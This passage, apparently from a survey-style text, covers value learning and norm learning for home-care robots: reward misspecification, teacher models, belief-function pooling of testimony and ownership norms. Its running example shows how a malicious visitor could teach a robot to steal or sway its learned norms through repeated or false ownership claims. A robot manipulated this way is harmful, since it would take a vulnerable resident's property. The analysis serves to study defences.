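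The first premise follows from the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set up, in which the robot's payoff is the human's reward. Their point about coffee doesn't help here, because the robot doesn't want cash for itself but does want Cal to have some. An engineer could reject the premise by making the resident the human in the game, no matter who is teaching. The robot would then treat Cal's behaviour as a fact about the flat, like the position of the chair, and would have no reason to serve him. This is probably a sensible default for a home-care robot, but the engineer has to choose it, since the robot can't infer from anyone's behaviour whose aims it ought to serve. The resident can also want things that are wrong, such as having the robot open a neighbour's letters.

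Appealing to Cal's informed preferences challenges the second premise only if he lacks information that would change what he wants. Suppose he believes that the resident is rich and would stop if he learned that the cash was for her rent. A robot that aimed at his informed preferences would then leave the cash alone. But Cederborg and Oudeyer define these preferences by what the teacher himself considers relevant, so if Cal knows about the rent and doesn't care, more information won't change what he wants. Their standard corrects a teacher's mistakes, including the frightened daughter's if she has misjudged the risk of a fall, but it doesn't correct ill will.

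A stronger reply is that value learning should aim to serve everyone the robot's actions affect, not just one person. The robot should pursue their considered aims, meaning what they would want if they were well informed and had thought it over. Suppose the theft is worth 10 to Cal, −20 to the resident and −5 to Ana, who would have to deal with the consequences. The total is −15, so a robot that adds up their rewards refuses, even without a rule about property. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending their game to groups with competing objectives, though Jeon and colleagues call how to combine people's preferences ethically an open problem.

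However, adding up what people actually want is not enough. If five visitors would each gain 5 from sharing the money, while the resident would lose 20 and Ana 5, the total is 0. A sixth visitor would make the total positive, and the theft would then count as right. Defenders of the reply would say that only the aims people hold on reflection should count, because on reflection most of the visitors would not want to live among people who rob an old woman whenever enough of them benefit.

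That may well be true, but it weakens the link between the robot's evidence and its target. The visitors' behaviour shows what they want now. To infer what they would want on reflection, the robot needs assumptions about what counts as good reflection, including whether it involves concern for the resident. If it does, those assumptions already contain much of the moral standard that the robot was meant to learn from people. If it doesn't, six callous visitors could reflect carefully and still want the money.

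## When the robot's model of the teacher is wrong

The argument about Cal's theft assumed that the robot infers his aims perfectly. In practice, a robot can infer someone's aims only by assuming how people act on what they want, and that assumption will always be partly wrong. Researchers call the mismatch between the assumption and the teacher's real behaviour misspecification.

Suppose the resident doesn't take her evening tablets three times in ten. If she forgets them, the robot should remind her. If she skips them because they make her dizzy, a nightly reminder only pesters her, and she may need to talk to her doctor. The robot's record of which tablets she took could be the same in both cases.

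### One behaviour, opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this problem extends. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and the planner $p$, which includes her habits, mistakes and biases, turns $R$ into behaviour. The robot sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. To make the robot's job as easy as possible, they assume it knows $\pi$ perfectly, so it can predict what she will do in every situation.

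In the tea example, suppose Ana always takes the long route round the resident's chair. At least three pairs produce this behaviour:

| Ana's planner | Reward for long route | Reward for short route | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Long route |
| Perverse: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Long route |
| Indifferent: takes the long route whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Long route |

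The rational Ana wants to keep the tea away from the chair. The perverse Ana wants to carry it past the chair but always does the opposite of what she wants. The indifferent Ana doesn't care about anything. The same construction works for any behaviour, because we can always assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

A robot can reduce some of the ambiguity in value learning by watching the person in other surroundings, but more observation cannot rule out the perverse explanation, because it fits Ana's behaviour in any surroundings.

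If the robot assumes nothing about the planner, every reward function is possible, and the robot cannot protect itself by being cautious. Suppose each route is worth between −1 and 1. The robot can lose at most 2, by taking a route worth −1 when the other is worth 1. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average in that case, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, in general, for any strategy, some possible reward function makes the robot lose at least half of the maximum possible loss.

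### Why simple explanations do not help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The perverse Ana seems contrived, so one might expect this principle to rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

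1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each pair in the table needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, such as "score 1 for what the policy does and 0 for anything else" and "pick the highest score". All three are therefore close to the simplest possible.
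3. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function takes hardly any more code. Even the true explanation of Ana's behaviour therefore has an opposite twin that is about as simple.
4. The true explanation is longer than the three in the table, because it has to record when and how far Ana's actions depart from her aims.

The rational pair in the table records no such departures. If Ana spilled the tea, the pair would include a reward for spilling it.

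The first three steps follow mathematically if the programming language can express these basic operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first. The fourth step is a conjecture, but it is plausible because a true account of a person's planner would have to include many quirks. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

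To choose the right explanation, a robot needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For example, it might assume that people rarely do the opposite of what they want, or that carers don't want to scald anyone. The noisy-rational model includes one such assumption, because a positive beta means that people choose better options more often, which rules out the perverse Ana. A robot can't get these assumptions from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want.

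Their poker example shows how much even a sensible observer has to assume. Alice has a strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is even better. Her reward functions in these two cases are opposites, and she is rational in both. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but would still have to know what each part of the reasoning represented.

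This result rules out value learning without assumptions, but it leaves open how accurate the assumptions have to be.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the robot's assumptions are harmless. Let $f$ be the robot's model of how people turn a reward function into behaviour, and let $g$ be how this person really does it. If her true reward function is $R^*$, she behaves according to $g(R^*)$. With unlimited data, the robot settles on some reward function $R_h$ that would explain this behaviour under its own model:

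$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The model is robust to the error if every $R_h$ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires both reward functions to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the robot cannot carry out the best policy and must choose another.

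A robot that assumes people behave optimally is not robust to any error, even by the weaker standard. A robot that uses the noisy-rational model correctly identifies the best policies for anyone who takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. But by the stricter standard, it is robust only to a wrong value of beta.

The tea example shows why a wrong beta does little harm here. Suppose Ana takes the long route on 88% of trips. A robot that assumes a beta of 1 infers that the long route is worth 2 more to her than the short one, because $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$. If her beta is really 2, the difference is 1. The robot's estimates of all such differences are twice as large as they should be, but it still ranks her options correctly.

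If the robot is wrong about how patient the resident is, it can reverse the ranking of her preferences. Suppose she can have plain tea now, worth 4 to her, or wait two minutes for tea with a warm scone, worth 12. She is impatient, and each minute of waiting halves the value, so that option is worth $12 \times 0.25 = 3$ to her when she chooses. With a beta of 1, she chooses plain tea 73% of the time.

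The robot knows that plain tea is worth 4 to her but assumes that each minute of waiting reduces the scone's value by only 10%. To explain her choices, the scone's value $x$ must satisfy $4 - 0.81x = 1$, so the robot infers a value of 3.7. When a scone is ready at once, the robot therefore brings her plain tea, although she values the scone three times as much as the tea.

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models, including one based on maximum entropy, is robust to a wrong discount rate or to wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. They find the result for discounting surprising, since engineers tend to choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. People may not have a constant rate at all. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites behavioural research in which people discount hyperbolically. For example,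 a treat might be worth half as much after a one-minute wait, a third as much after two minutes and a quarter as much after three, so each further minute matters less.

These proofs require an exact match, so a model can fail the test because of an error too small to matter. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between the inferred and true reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. Subtracting one reward function from the other would be misleading, because $R$ and $100R$ differ greatly in value but rank all policies the same way, while $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ differ little but rank them in opposite orders. A model is $\epsilon$-robust to an error if the distance never exceeds $\epsilon$. The analysis suggests that very mild misspecification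 can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

This worst-case result doesn't show how often such errors occur. Chan and colleagues (2021), whose experiments Skalse and Abate review, also found that wrong models of humans can cause large errors, but that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Improving these models is therefore worthwhile, even if none will be exactly right.

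### People who act and people who teach

A robot can also be wrong about whether someone is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if she does what is best for the task, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to inform the robot, like the person who made one paperclip and one staple. A literal robot assumes people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes they are teaching.

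In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn from a demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. If both are allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the person walks on the pavement. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes she is literal estimates the probability that the grass is forbidden at $1/(1+0.5)$, or about 0.67. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic is certain that the grass is forbidden, because she would otherwise have walked on it. That conclusion is far too strong if she was only walking home.

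Milli and Dragan prove that the literal assumption is safer. Let $U(H,R)$ be the payoff that a human $H$ and a robot $R$ share. $H_0$ is the literal human, and the literal robot $R_0$ is the best possible partner for her. The pedagogic human $H_1$ adapts her behaviour to $R_0$ and does at least as well with it as $H_0$ does. The pedagogic robot $R_1$ is the best possible partner for $H_1$. Then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

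Each inequality follows from one of these definitions. $H_0$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as with $R_1$, because $R_0$ is her best partner. The pedagogic human, $H_1$, is defined to do at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does. $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_1$ as with $R_0$, because $R_1$ is her best partner. A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

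The proof holds only if the human and the robot have the same goal. It would not cover Cal if the robot worked for the resident, because Cal might then choose his demonstrations to mislead the robot.

For their experiment, Milli and Dragan used data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The second group knew that a learner would see their demonstration, and they also earned money for the learner's points. The second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to go over safe tiles repeatedly.

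As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people inferred the reward function less accurately than the literal robot with pedagogic people. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that people differ. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people in the literal group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in this simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

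A model that predicts people better does not always help the robot infer what they want. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small numerical example, illustrated here with a resident who sometimes wants tea. On three occasions when she wanted tea, she rang a bell twice and did nothing once. On six occasions when she didn't want tea, she did nothing twice and waved the robot away four times. Model A predicts exactly these proportions. Model B wrongly predicts that when she doesn't want tea, she does nothing two times in three.

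Doing nothing is the resident's only ambiguous behavior, and in two of the three cases where she did nothing, she didn't want tea. Starting from even odds, model A gives a 1/2 probability that she doesn't want tea, and model B gives 2/3, which is correct. Model B gets the right answer because its error cancels the error in the starting odds. The resident wanted tea on only a third of the occasions, and if the robot had started from that figure, model A would also have given 2/3. An engineer should therefore test the robot's inferences about what people want as well as its predictions of what they do.

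### Noticing that nothing fits

No model of people is perfect, so a robot would benefit from noticing when its model fails. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) let the robot estimate beta for each piece of teaching instead of fixing it in advance. Beta comes out high when some reward function explains a demonstration well, and low when none does, because the person then seems to be acting at random. They call this estimate the robot's situational confidence.

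Suppose Ana carries the tea through the hall three times because the floor by the chair creaks and the resident is asleep. The robot's model doesn't include noise. It allows only that Ana cares about distance from the chair or about speed, and the hall route is worth 0 in both cases. The long route is still worth 2 if she cares about distance, and the short one 1 if she cares about speed. With beta fixed at 1, the model predicts that she would take the hall with probability $1/(e^2+2) = 0.11$ if she cared about distance, and $1/(e+2) = 0.21$ if she cared about speed. After three trips, none of them by the fastest route, the robot assigns a probability of 89% to her caring about speed.

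If the robot also considers a beta of 0, at which all three routes are equally likely, it reaches a better conclusion. Starting from even odds, it becomes 87% sure that beta is 0, meaning that neither explanation fits. The probability that she cares about speed rises only from 50% to 55%.

For full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues do the same calculation on a larger scale. The robot scores a path by a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from a laptop. It considers 19 combinations of weights and nine values of beta from 0.01 to 100, and compares each demonstration with 1,500 other possible paths. If beta is low for every combination, the robot can ask the person what she meant or ignore the demonstration.

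Pushes on a moving arm require a faster method:

1. The robot calculates how the push $u$ would bend its path, and how this would change the features it knows about.
2. It finds the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed those features by the same amount.
3. It estimates beta from the wasted effort:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

4. It uses recordings of earlier pushes, whose purpose the researchers knew, to convert $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the person meant to change a feature the robot knows.
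5. It adjusts its weights in proportion to the resulting probability $w$ that a known feature explains the push. With $w = 1$ it learns as much as an ordinary robot would, and with $w = 0$ it learns nothing.

Here $k$ is the number of independent directions in which a person can push, and $\lambda$ is how much she minds the effort. Take $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, and suppose the robot knows only about height above the table. If Ana pushes almost straight down with strength 5, and a downward push of 4.9 would have had the same effect on height, $\hat\beta$ is about 1. If she pushes mostly sideways with strength 5, and a downward push of 1 would have had the same effect on height, $\hat\beta$ is about 0.04.

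### The robot-arm experiments

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, the robot's confidence was low for every combination of weights.

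The method partly failed from a different starting position. People again tried to protect their bodies, but some of their paths also stayed well away from the laptop. From these paths, the robot confidently concluded that people cared about the laptop. Other paths didn't avoid the laptop, and with all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot was less confident but still leaned towards the wrong explanation.

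In a separate experiment, 12 people pushed the arm to correct its mistakes. In two of the four tasks, the robot's model included the feature they were correcting, and estimating beta made no significant difference to how close the robot came to the desired path. In the other two, the model lacked that feature. For example, people tried to turn a cup upright when the model did not include the cup's angle. A robot with a fixed beta tended to interpret such pushes as preferences about something else, such as height above the table. When the robot estimated beta instead, it came significantly closer to the desired path, and participants reported less unintended learning. They did not report that it understood them or completed the task any better, which makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction to the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

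These were small studies of simple movements with a few features. Bobu and colleagues expect the method to need far more varied data when the robot can represent more reward functions, because some wrong explanation will then usually fit the data.

### Ana, Ben and Cal

The method would help when Ben stumbles and knocks the arm sideways. The push is an inefficient way to change any feature the robot knows, so the robot learns little from it. But if he knocks the arm straight down, the push looks like an efficient request to stay closer to the table. A low beta also can't distinguish Ben's accident from Ana's detour through the hall, which had a good reason that the robot could not represent. Asking is therefore better than ignoring the person, at least when the robot has time, because Ben can say that he tripped and Ana can explain that the floor creaks.

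Cal's demonstrations are smooth and consistent. If the robot can represent a reward for cash in Cal's hand, that reward explains them almost perfectly. The robot then estimates a high beta and learns from Cal with more confidence than from Ben. If the robot has no feature for cash, it might set Cal's demonstrations aside because it cannot explain them. That protection would be accidental, and it could fail as it did in the laptop experiment. A robot that has learned to fetch tablets may well have a feature for bringing people things from drawers, which would also explain the theft.

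Giving the robot more features to help it understand Ana would therefore also help it learn Cal's aims. Even a feature that represents taking other people's property would not stop Cal, because the robot would still learn from him whether to count that as good or bad.

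## Learning a community's norms

The robot cannot learn from Cal whether taking other people's property is wrong, but it could learn what the people around him think. The resident, her relatives, the carers and the neighbours would nearly all say that visitors should stay out of her cash drawer. If the robot learned that norm from them, it would have a reason to reject Cal's lesson, however smoothly he performed it.

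### The parts of a norm

In the norm "visitors must not open the resident's drawer", the behaviour is opening the drawer, the context is a visit and the status is impermissible, rather than obligatory or optional.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) adds two conditions about the community. Enough people must follow the norm, and enough must demand that others follow it. The second condition separates norms from preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee, but this is only a widespread preference because they don't demand it of each other. They do demand that others queue for the coffee, so queueing is a norm.

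In a later paper, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write a norm as

$$N = \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$$

where $S$ is the community, $C$ the context, $A$ the action and $P$ the extent to which people comply. $D_f$ is the status, with a force $f$ that runs from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for permission, to +1 for the strongest demand. People largely agree on how to order everyday terms on such a scale, with "frowned upon" weaker than "forbidden".

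Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which state what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which state what people should do. The two can differ. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) give the example of cheating, which is quite common although few people would call it permissible. They therefore store how often people do something separately from its normative status, and they don't require the two to match. This is probably the safer choice for a robot. If half the visitors to a care home took the residents' biscuits, the residents could still object when the robot did the same.

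Norms also depend heavily on where people are. Malle, Rosen and their co-authors showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library and a restaurant, and gave them up to a minute per scene to list what one is supposed to do there, or what is not allowed. Of the 80 most common "supposed to" answers (ten for each of eight scenes), 70 came up in only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 most common "not allowed" answers. The scenes differed greatly, which exaggerates the effect, but a robot still has to recognise its surroundings before it can apply what it has learned.

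### Four kinds of evidence

Malle and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence from which people learn norms. The most direct is an explicit instruction, on a sign or in speech, but people seldom state the rules they live by. Another is common behaviour, as when someone new to a cafeteria watches whether others clear their own tables. But common behaviour doesn't always reveal a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people queue for ice cream and eat it, but only the queueing follows a norm.

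The consequences of an action help to tell the two apart. Everyone at the ice-cream stand would rather be served at once, so their waiting suggests that they are following a norm. The remaining kind of evidence is approval or disapproval, such as scolding someone who pushes in. Harsher scolding suggests a stronger norm.

A robot that only watches people will learn little about prohibitions. When people obey one, there is usually nothing to see, and nobody praises a visitor for leaving a drawer shut. In an honest household, the robot would see hardly any evidence of the norm that protects the resident's money. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend building in some legal, moral and social norms and letting the robot learn the rest. They accept that some teachers will try to corrupt a robot, and they trust the community to counteract this. That trust is reasonable if Ana and the family are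 in the flat most days, but less so if the robot spends its afternoons alone with Cal.

A robot that uses a language model to learn norms would still need evidence from the community it works in. Language models are trained on text that contains many statements about what people should do, but the models that Ng and Kasneci tested reflected some cultures much better than others.

### Can a reward function represent norms?

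Value learning turns everything the robot observes into one reward function. Malle, Scheutz and their co-authors argue that this loses distinctions that matter for norms. Suppose a robot watches breakfast in a shared house, where all the residents put milk in their coffee and rinse their cups. A reward function that explains both habits might give 2 points for milk and 2 for rinsing. When a guest arrives, the robot should ask how she likes her coffee, but it should rinse the cup whatever she prefers. The equal scores give it no reason to treat milk and rinsing differently.

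A reward function can also fail to capture that some norms apply only to some people. Malle and colleagues expect a robot watching a classroom to conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules, because she behaves differently from the pupils. A robot that has learned only which action scores best also cannot identify when two norms conflict, because it has no record of either.

Engineers can try to capture a community's norms with a richer reward function. They can add the person's role to the state, so that a pupil loses points for speaking without raising a hand but the teacher does not. They can also keep separate scores for what each person likes and what the group demands. Systems of this kind already work, at least on simple tasks. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) describes a robot that estimates a reward function whose best policies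 are the most likely to satisfy the norms its teacher has in mind. In a simulated grid of rooms, the robot learned to reach its goal with few norm violations.

Malle and colleagues anticipate this reply in their 2020 paper and raise two objections. The first is that a norm can favour one of two actions with the same outcome, such as delivering news politely instead of bluntly. This is not a strong objection, because a reward function can score actions as well as outcomes. The second is harder to answer. Engineers can measure a minute or a kilowatt-hour saved, and its value stays the same, but nobody can measure the value of politeness in the same units, and that value changes with the situation.

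They propose the reverse, treating efficiency as one more norm. Suppose "be quick" has a force of 0.3 and "announce yourself before entering a patient's room" has a force of 0.6. Announcing itself slows the robot down, for a penalty of 0.3, while entering silently carries a penalty of 0.6, so the robot announces itself. It gets no reward for obeying a norm, because otherwise it would keep accumulating reward for every object it wasn't crashing into.

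Minimising the total penalty for norm violations is mathematically the same as maximising a reward made up entirely of penalties. The argument of Malle, Scheutz and their co-authors therefore does not show that reward functions are unsuitable, but it is right about what the robot should store. A robot that keeps each norm as a separate entry, with its community, context and force, can explain what it did and correct one entry without relearning the others. It can still add up the penalties when it has to act.

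### Learning from what people say

Normative testimony is a statement of what should or should not be done. It is a good source for prohibitions because people can state a prohibition even when nobody is breaking it. But speakers can be vague or insincere, and they can disagree.

Olson and Forbus built a program that extracts norms from English sentences and uses Dempster-Shafer theory, the method mentioned earlier for pooling testimony, to combine them. They later worked out a full theory of how to learn a group's norms this way. In their example, you visit a friend, Mary, on an island where you don't know the customs. She whispers in the library that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Later a barista called Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, shouts at a customer to put on his shoes. You have to work out from this conflicting evidence what the islanders believe about shoes.

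Wearing shoes could be required, optional or forbidden. Mary's remark rules out "required" but leaves open which of the other two is right. In Dempster-Shafer theory, you can give weight, called mass, to a set of answers without dividing it among them. If you think Mary's remark is 90% reliable, you put a mass of 0.9 on the set {optional, forbidden}. The other 0.1 goes to the set of all three answers, which means "no information". Demarcus was under pressure from his boss, so you treat his remark as only 30% reliable and put 0.3 on "required" and 0.7 on "no information".

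Dempster's rule combines the two by multiplying every mass from one speaker by every mass from the other. Each product goes to the answers that both sets have in common:

| | Mary: not required (0.9) | Mary: no information (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demarcus: required (0.3) | Contradiction, 0.27 | Required, 0.03 |
| Demarcus: no information (0.7) | Not required, 0.63 | No information, 0.07 |

No answer fits both "required" and "not required", so the rule discards the contradictory 0.27 and divides the other masses by what is left:

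$$m(c) = \frac{\sum_{a \cap b = c} m_1(a)\,m_2(b)}{1-K}, \qquad K = 0.27$$

This gives a mass of 0.863 to "not required", 0.041 to "required" and 0.096 to "no information". The belief in an answer is the mass that directly supports it, which is 0.863 for "not required". Its plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict it, or $0.863 + 0.096 = 0.959$. You accept a norm if the average of its belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. Here the average is 0.911, so you conclude that the islanders don't require shoes.

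You still don't know whether they forbid shoes. "Optional" has a belief of 0, because nobody has said that shoes are optional, and a plausibility of 0.959. The average is 0.48, which is far too low. The main advantage of belief functions is that a claim gets no belief until there is evidence for it. In ordinary probability theory, someone who has heard nothing might give each of the three statuses a probability of one third, and "not required" would then start at two thirds just because it covers two of them. With belief functions, it starts with a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

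The two researchers chose the threshold of 0.9 arbitrarily, and a lower one would make the hearer more gullible. Any threshold above 0.5 prevents the hearer from accepting two incompatible norms. An answer averages more than 0.5 only if belief in it is greater than belief in its opposite, which cannot be true of two incompatible answers at once.

### How much one speaker can decide

Dempster's rule has a flaw when the hearer is completely sure of someone. If Mary's reliability is 1, everything Demarcus says about shoes being required goes into the contradiction cell, which the rule discards. A hundred people agreeing with him would make no difference. The theory therefore adds a doubt term. Before combining the evidence, the hearer moves a small share of any completely certain testimony, by default 0.1, to "no information". Mary's mass then drops from 1 to 0.9, and other people can outweigh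 her. A second barista as unreliable as Demarcus would reduce the average for "not required" to 0.86, and the hearer would no longer accept it.

The doubt term does not help if nobody disagrees. A single statement with a reliability of 0.8 has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1, which average 0.9. So one person's statement can determine what a whole island is taken to believe if the others have not spoken. The researchers acknowledge that their method counts silent members along with those who have given evidence.

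The researchers also acknowledge that one person can sway the robot by repeating a claim. Reprocessing the same remark changes nothing, but if the speaker says it again on another day, the robot counts it as new evidence. Suppose Ana tells the robot that visitors must not take cash from the drawer and Cal says that it is optional, both with a reliability of 0.9. The average for each claim is 0.5, so the robot accepts neither. If Cal repeats his claim the next day, "optional" rises to 0.91, and the robot accepts it as the household's norm. Counting only each person's latest statement would solve this, and they plan to explore that change.

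A more basic problem is how to estimate the reliabilities, since nobody can directly observe whether Mary meant what she said. The researchers suggest that the hearer asks how often she herself would speak her mind in that situation, for example when whispering to a friend or with an angry boss nearby. A robot has no such experience to draw on, which they call a "cold start problem". Even with experience, it may be wrong to assume that other people are like itself. A robot that always tells the truth, for instance, would overestimate how reliable other people are.

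### A description, not a recommendation

In this theory, a speaker is reliable as long as he sincerely states what he believes. If Cal thinks that visitors may take cash and says so, he is a fully reliable witness to his own norms. The researchers' earlier program instead used the weights to represent how much it trusted each speaker morally. They changed this because that program could not learn the norms of an immoral population, whose members it would hardly trust.

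The change makes sense if the aim is to find out what a group believes. For the same reason, the theory does not assume that people are consistent. Members of a group may believe that harming people is wrong and that war harms people without believing that war is wrong. A robot that assumed they had drawn this conclusion would predict their behaviour badly.

But a correct description of a group's norms doesn't show that anyone should follow them. If six visitors agreed that it was fine to take the resident's money, the robot would learn that norm accurately. The researchers therefore say that the method should not guide a robot's actions without explicit moral guardrails, which would have to block some of the norms it learns. They think its proper uses are predicting what people will do and finding beliefs that need correcting. The description also depends on whose statements the robot collects,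 so somebody has to decide whose norms count.

### When people change their minds

People often add exceptions to their own norms. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) sets out rules for keeping track of them. If the resident says, "Don't open my drawer," the robot infers that it must not open the drawer to look for cash either, because a prohibition covers every more specific version of the behaviour. An obligation extends to more general versions instead, so "wear a helmet" implies that one must wear some head protection, but "cook dinner" does not imply that one must cook vegetables.

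Each of these inferences holds only until the person says something that contradicts it. If the resident later asks the robot to fetch her glasses from the drawer, her request makes an exception for the glasses, but the ban on looking for cash stands. If she had asked for the glasses first and banned opening the drawer afterwards, the ban would cover the glasses too. The robot applies these rules to each person's norms separately, so when Cal says that opening the drawer is fine, it updates only its record of Cal's norms.

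### Ownership

To apply a norm about the resident's cash, the robot has to know that the cash is hers. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns who owns what and which actions are forbidden because of ownership. They imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" From this, the robot can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

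The system stores these three kinds of information separately, as a probability that each person owns each object, a list of permissions for particular objects, and general rules such as "don't throw away anything that someone owns". To learn a rule from examples, it starts with a blanket ban and adds conditions until the rule covers the forbidden objects and as few of the allowed ones as possible. When someone states a rule directly, it assumes the speaker may have left out a condition but did not mean anything broader. For example, "don't touch my stuff" could mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but not "don't touch anyone's stuff".

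The robot can also use a rule to work out who owns something. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a box belongs to the resident, its only possible owner, and a 20% chance that the box contains medicine. The robot knows the rule against throwing away owned things and another against throwing away medicine. The probability that at least one rule applies to the box is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$. If someone now tells the robot not to throw the box away, the probability that the resident owns it rises to $0.3/0.44$, or about 0.68.

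Tan and colleagues tested rule learning in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, who each owned five blocks. The robot had to discover three rules from permissions for individual blocks. One rule banned throwing away any owned block, another banned picking up a particular person's blocks, and the third banned collecting red blocks. The table shows how often the learned rules gave the right answer.

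| Share of permissions taught | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time. In a further test, the simulated robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, learning the rules only from people's corrections. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that learned nothing. These are good results for so few examples, but a flat has far more kinds of object and far less tidy rules.

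Tan and colleagues also ran the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. After one person had stopped it from throwing away an object by saying "that's mine", it refused a second person's order to throw the object away. But when the second person claimed he was the only owner, the robot accepted the claim and threw the object away. Cal could get the cash by making the same claim. The system can represent the norm that protects the resident, but it needs some way to check a claim of ownership, such as asking her.

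### Rules about time

Many norms concern the order of events, such as knocking before entering. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) describes how Kasenberg and Scheutz write norms in linear temporal logic, which adds "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The knocking norm can be written as "the robot stays outside until it has knocked".

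The penalty for violating a norm is the fewest time steps one would have to delete from the robot's behaviour for the rest to comply. Later steps count for less. If the robot carries hot tea near the resident's chair for three steps of a ten-step trip, the penalty under the norm "never carry hot tea near the chair" is about 3. When norms conflict, the robot multiplies each penalty by the norm's importance and chooses the behaviour with the lowest expected total.

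The method infers a norm from a person's behaviour by searching for a short formula that the person violates much less than someone moving at random would. Suppose Ana never takes the tea near the chair, but someone moving at random would do so for three steps. Ignoring the discount for later steps, the formula about the chair scores $0 - 3 = -3$, and lower is better. "Never walk on the ceiling" scores $0 - 0 = 0$, because someone moving at random would not violate it either. The method therefore ignores rules that are true of everyone. A companion method estimates from behaviour how important each norm is to the person.

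In simple simulations, the method found norms that explained the behaviour it observed. The formulas are also easier to read than a table of rewards. But on its own the method cannot tell a norm from a habit or a precaution. Cal never opens the drawer while Ana is in the room, and someone acting at random sometimes would, so "never open the drawer while Ana is in the room" would score well as one of his norms. Kasenberg also notes that the logic can express that something always happens, but not that it ought to happen.

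### How people teach norms

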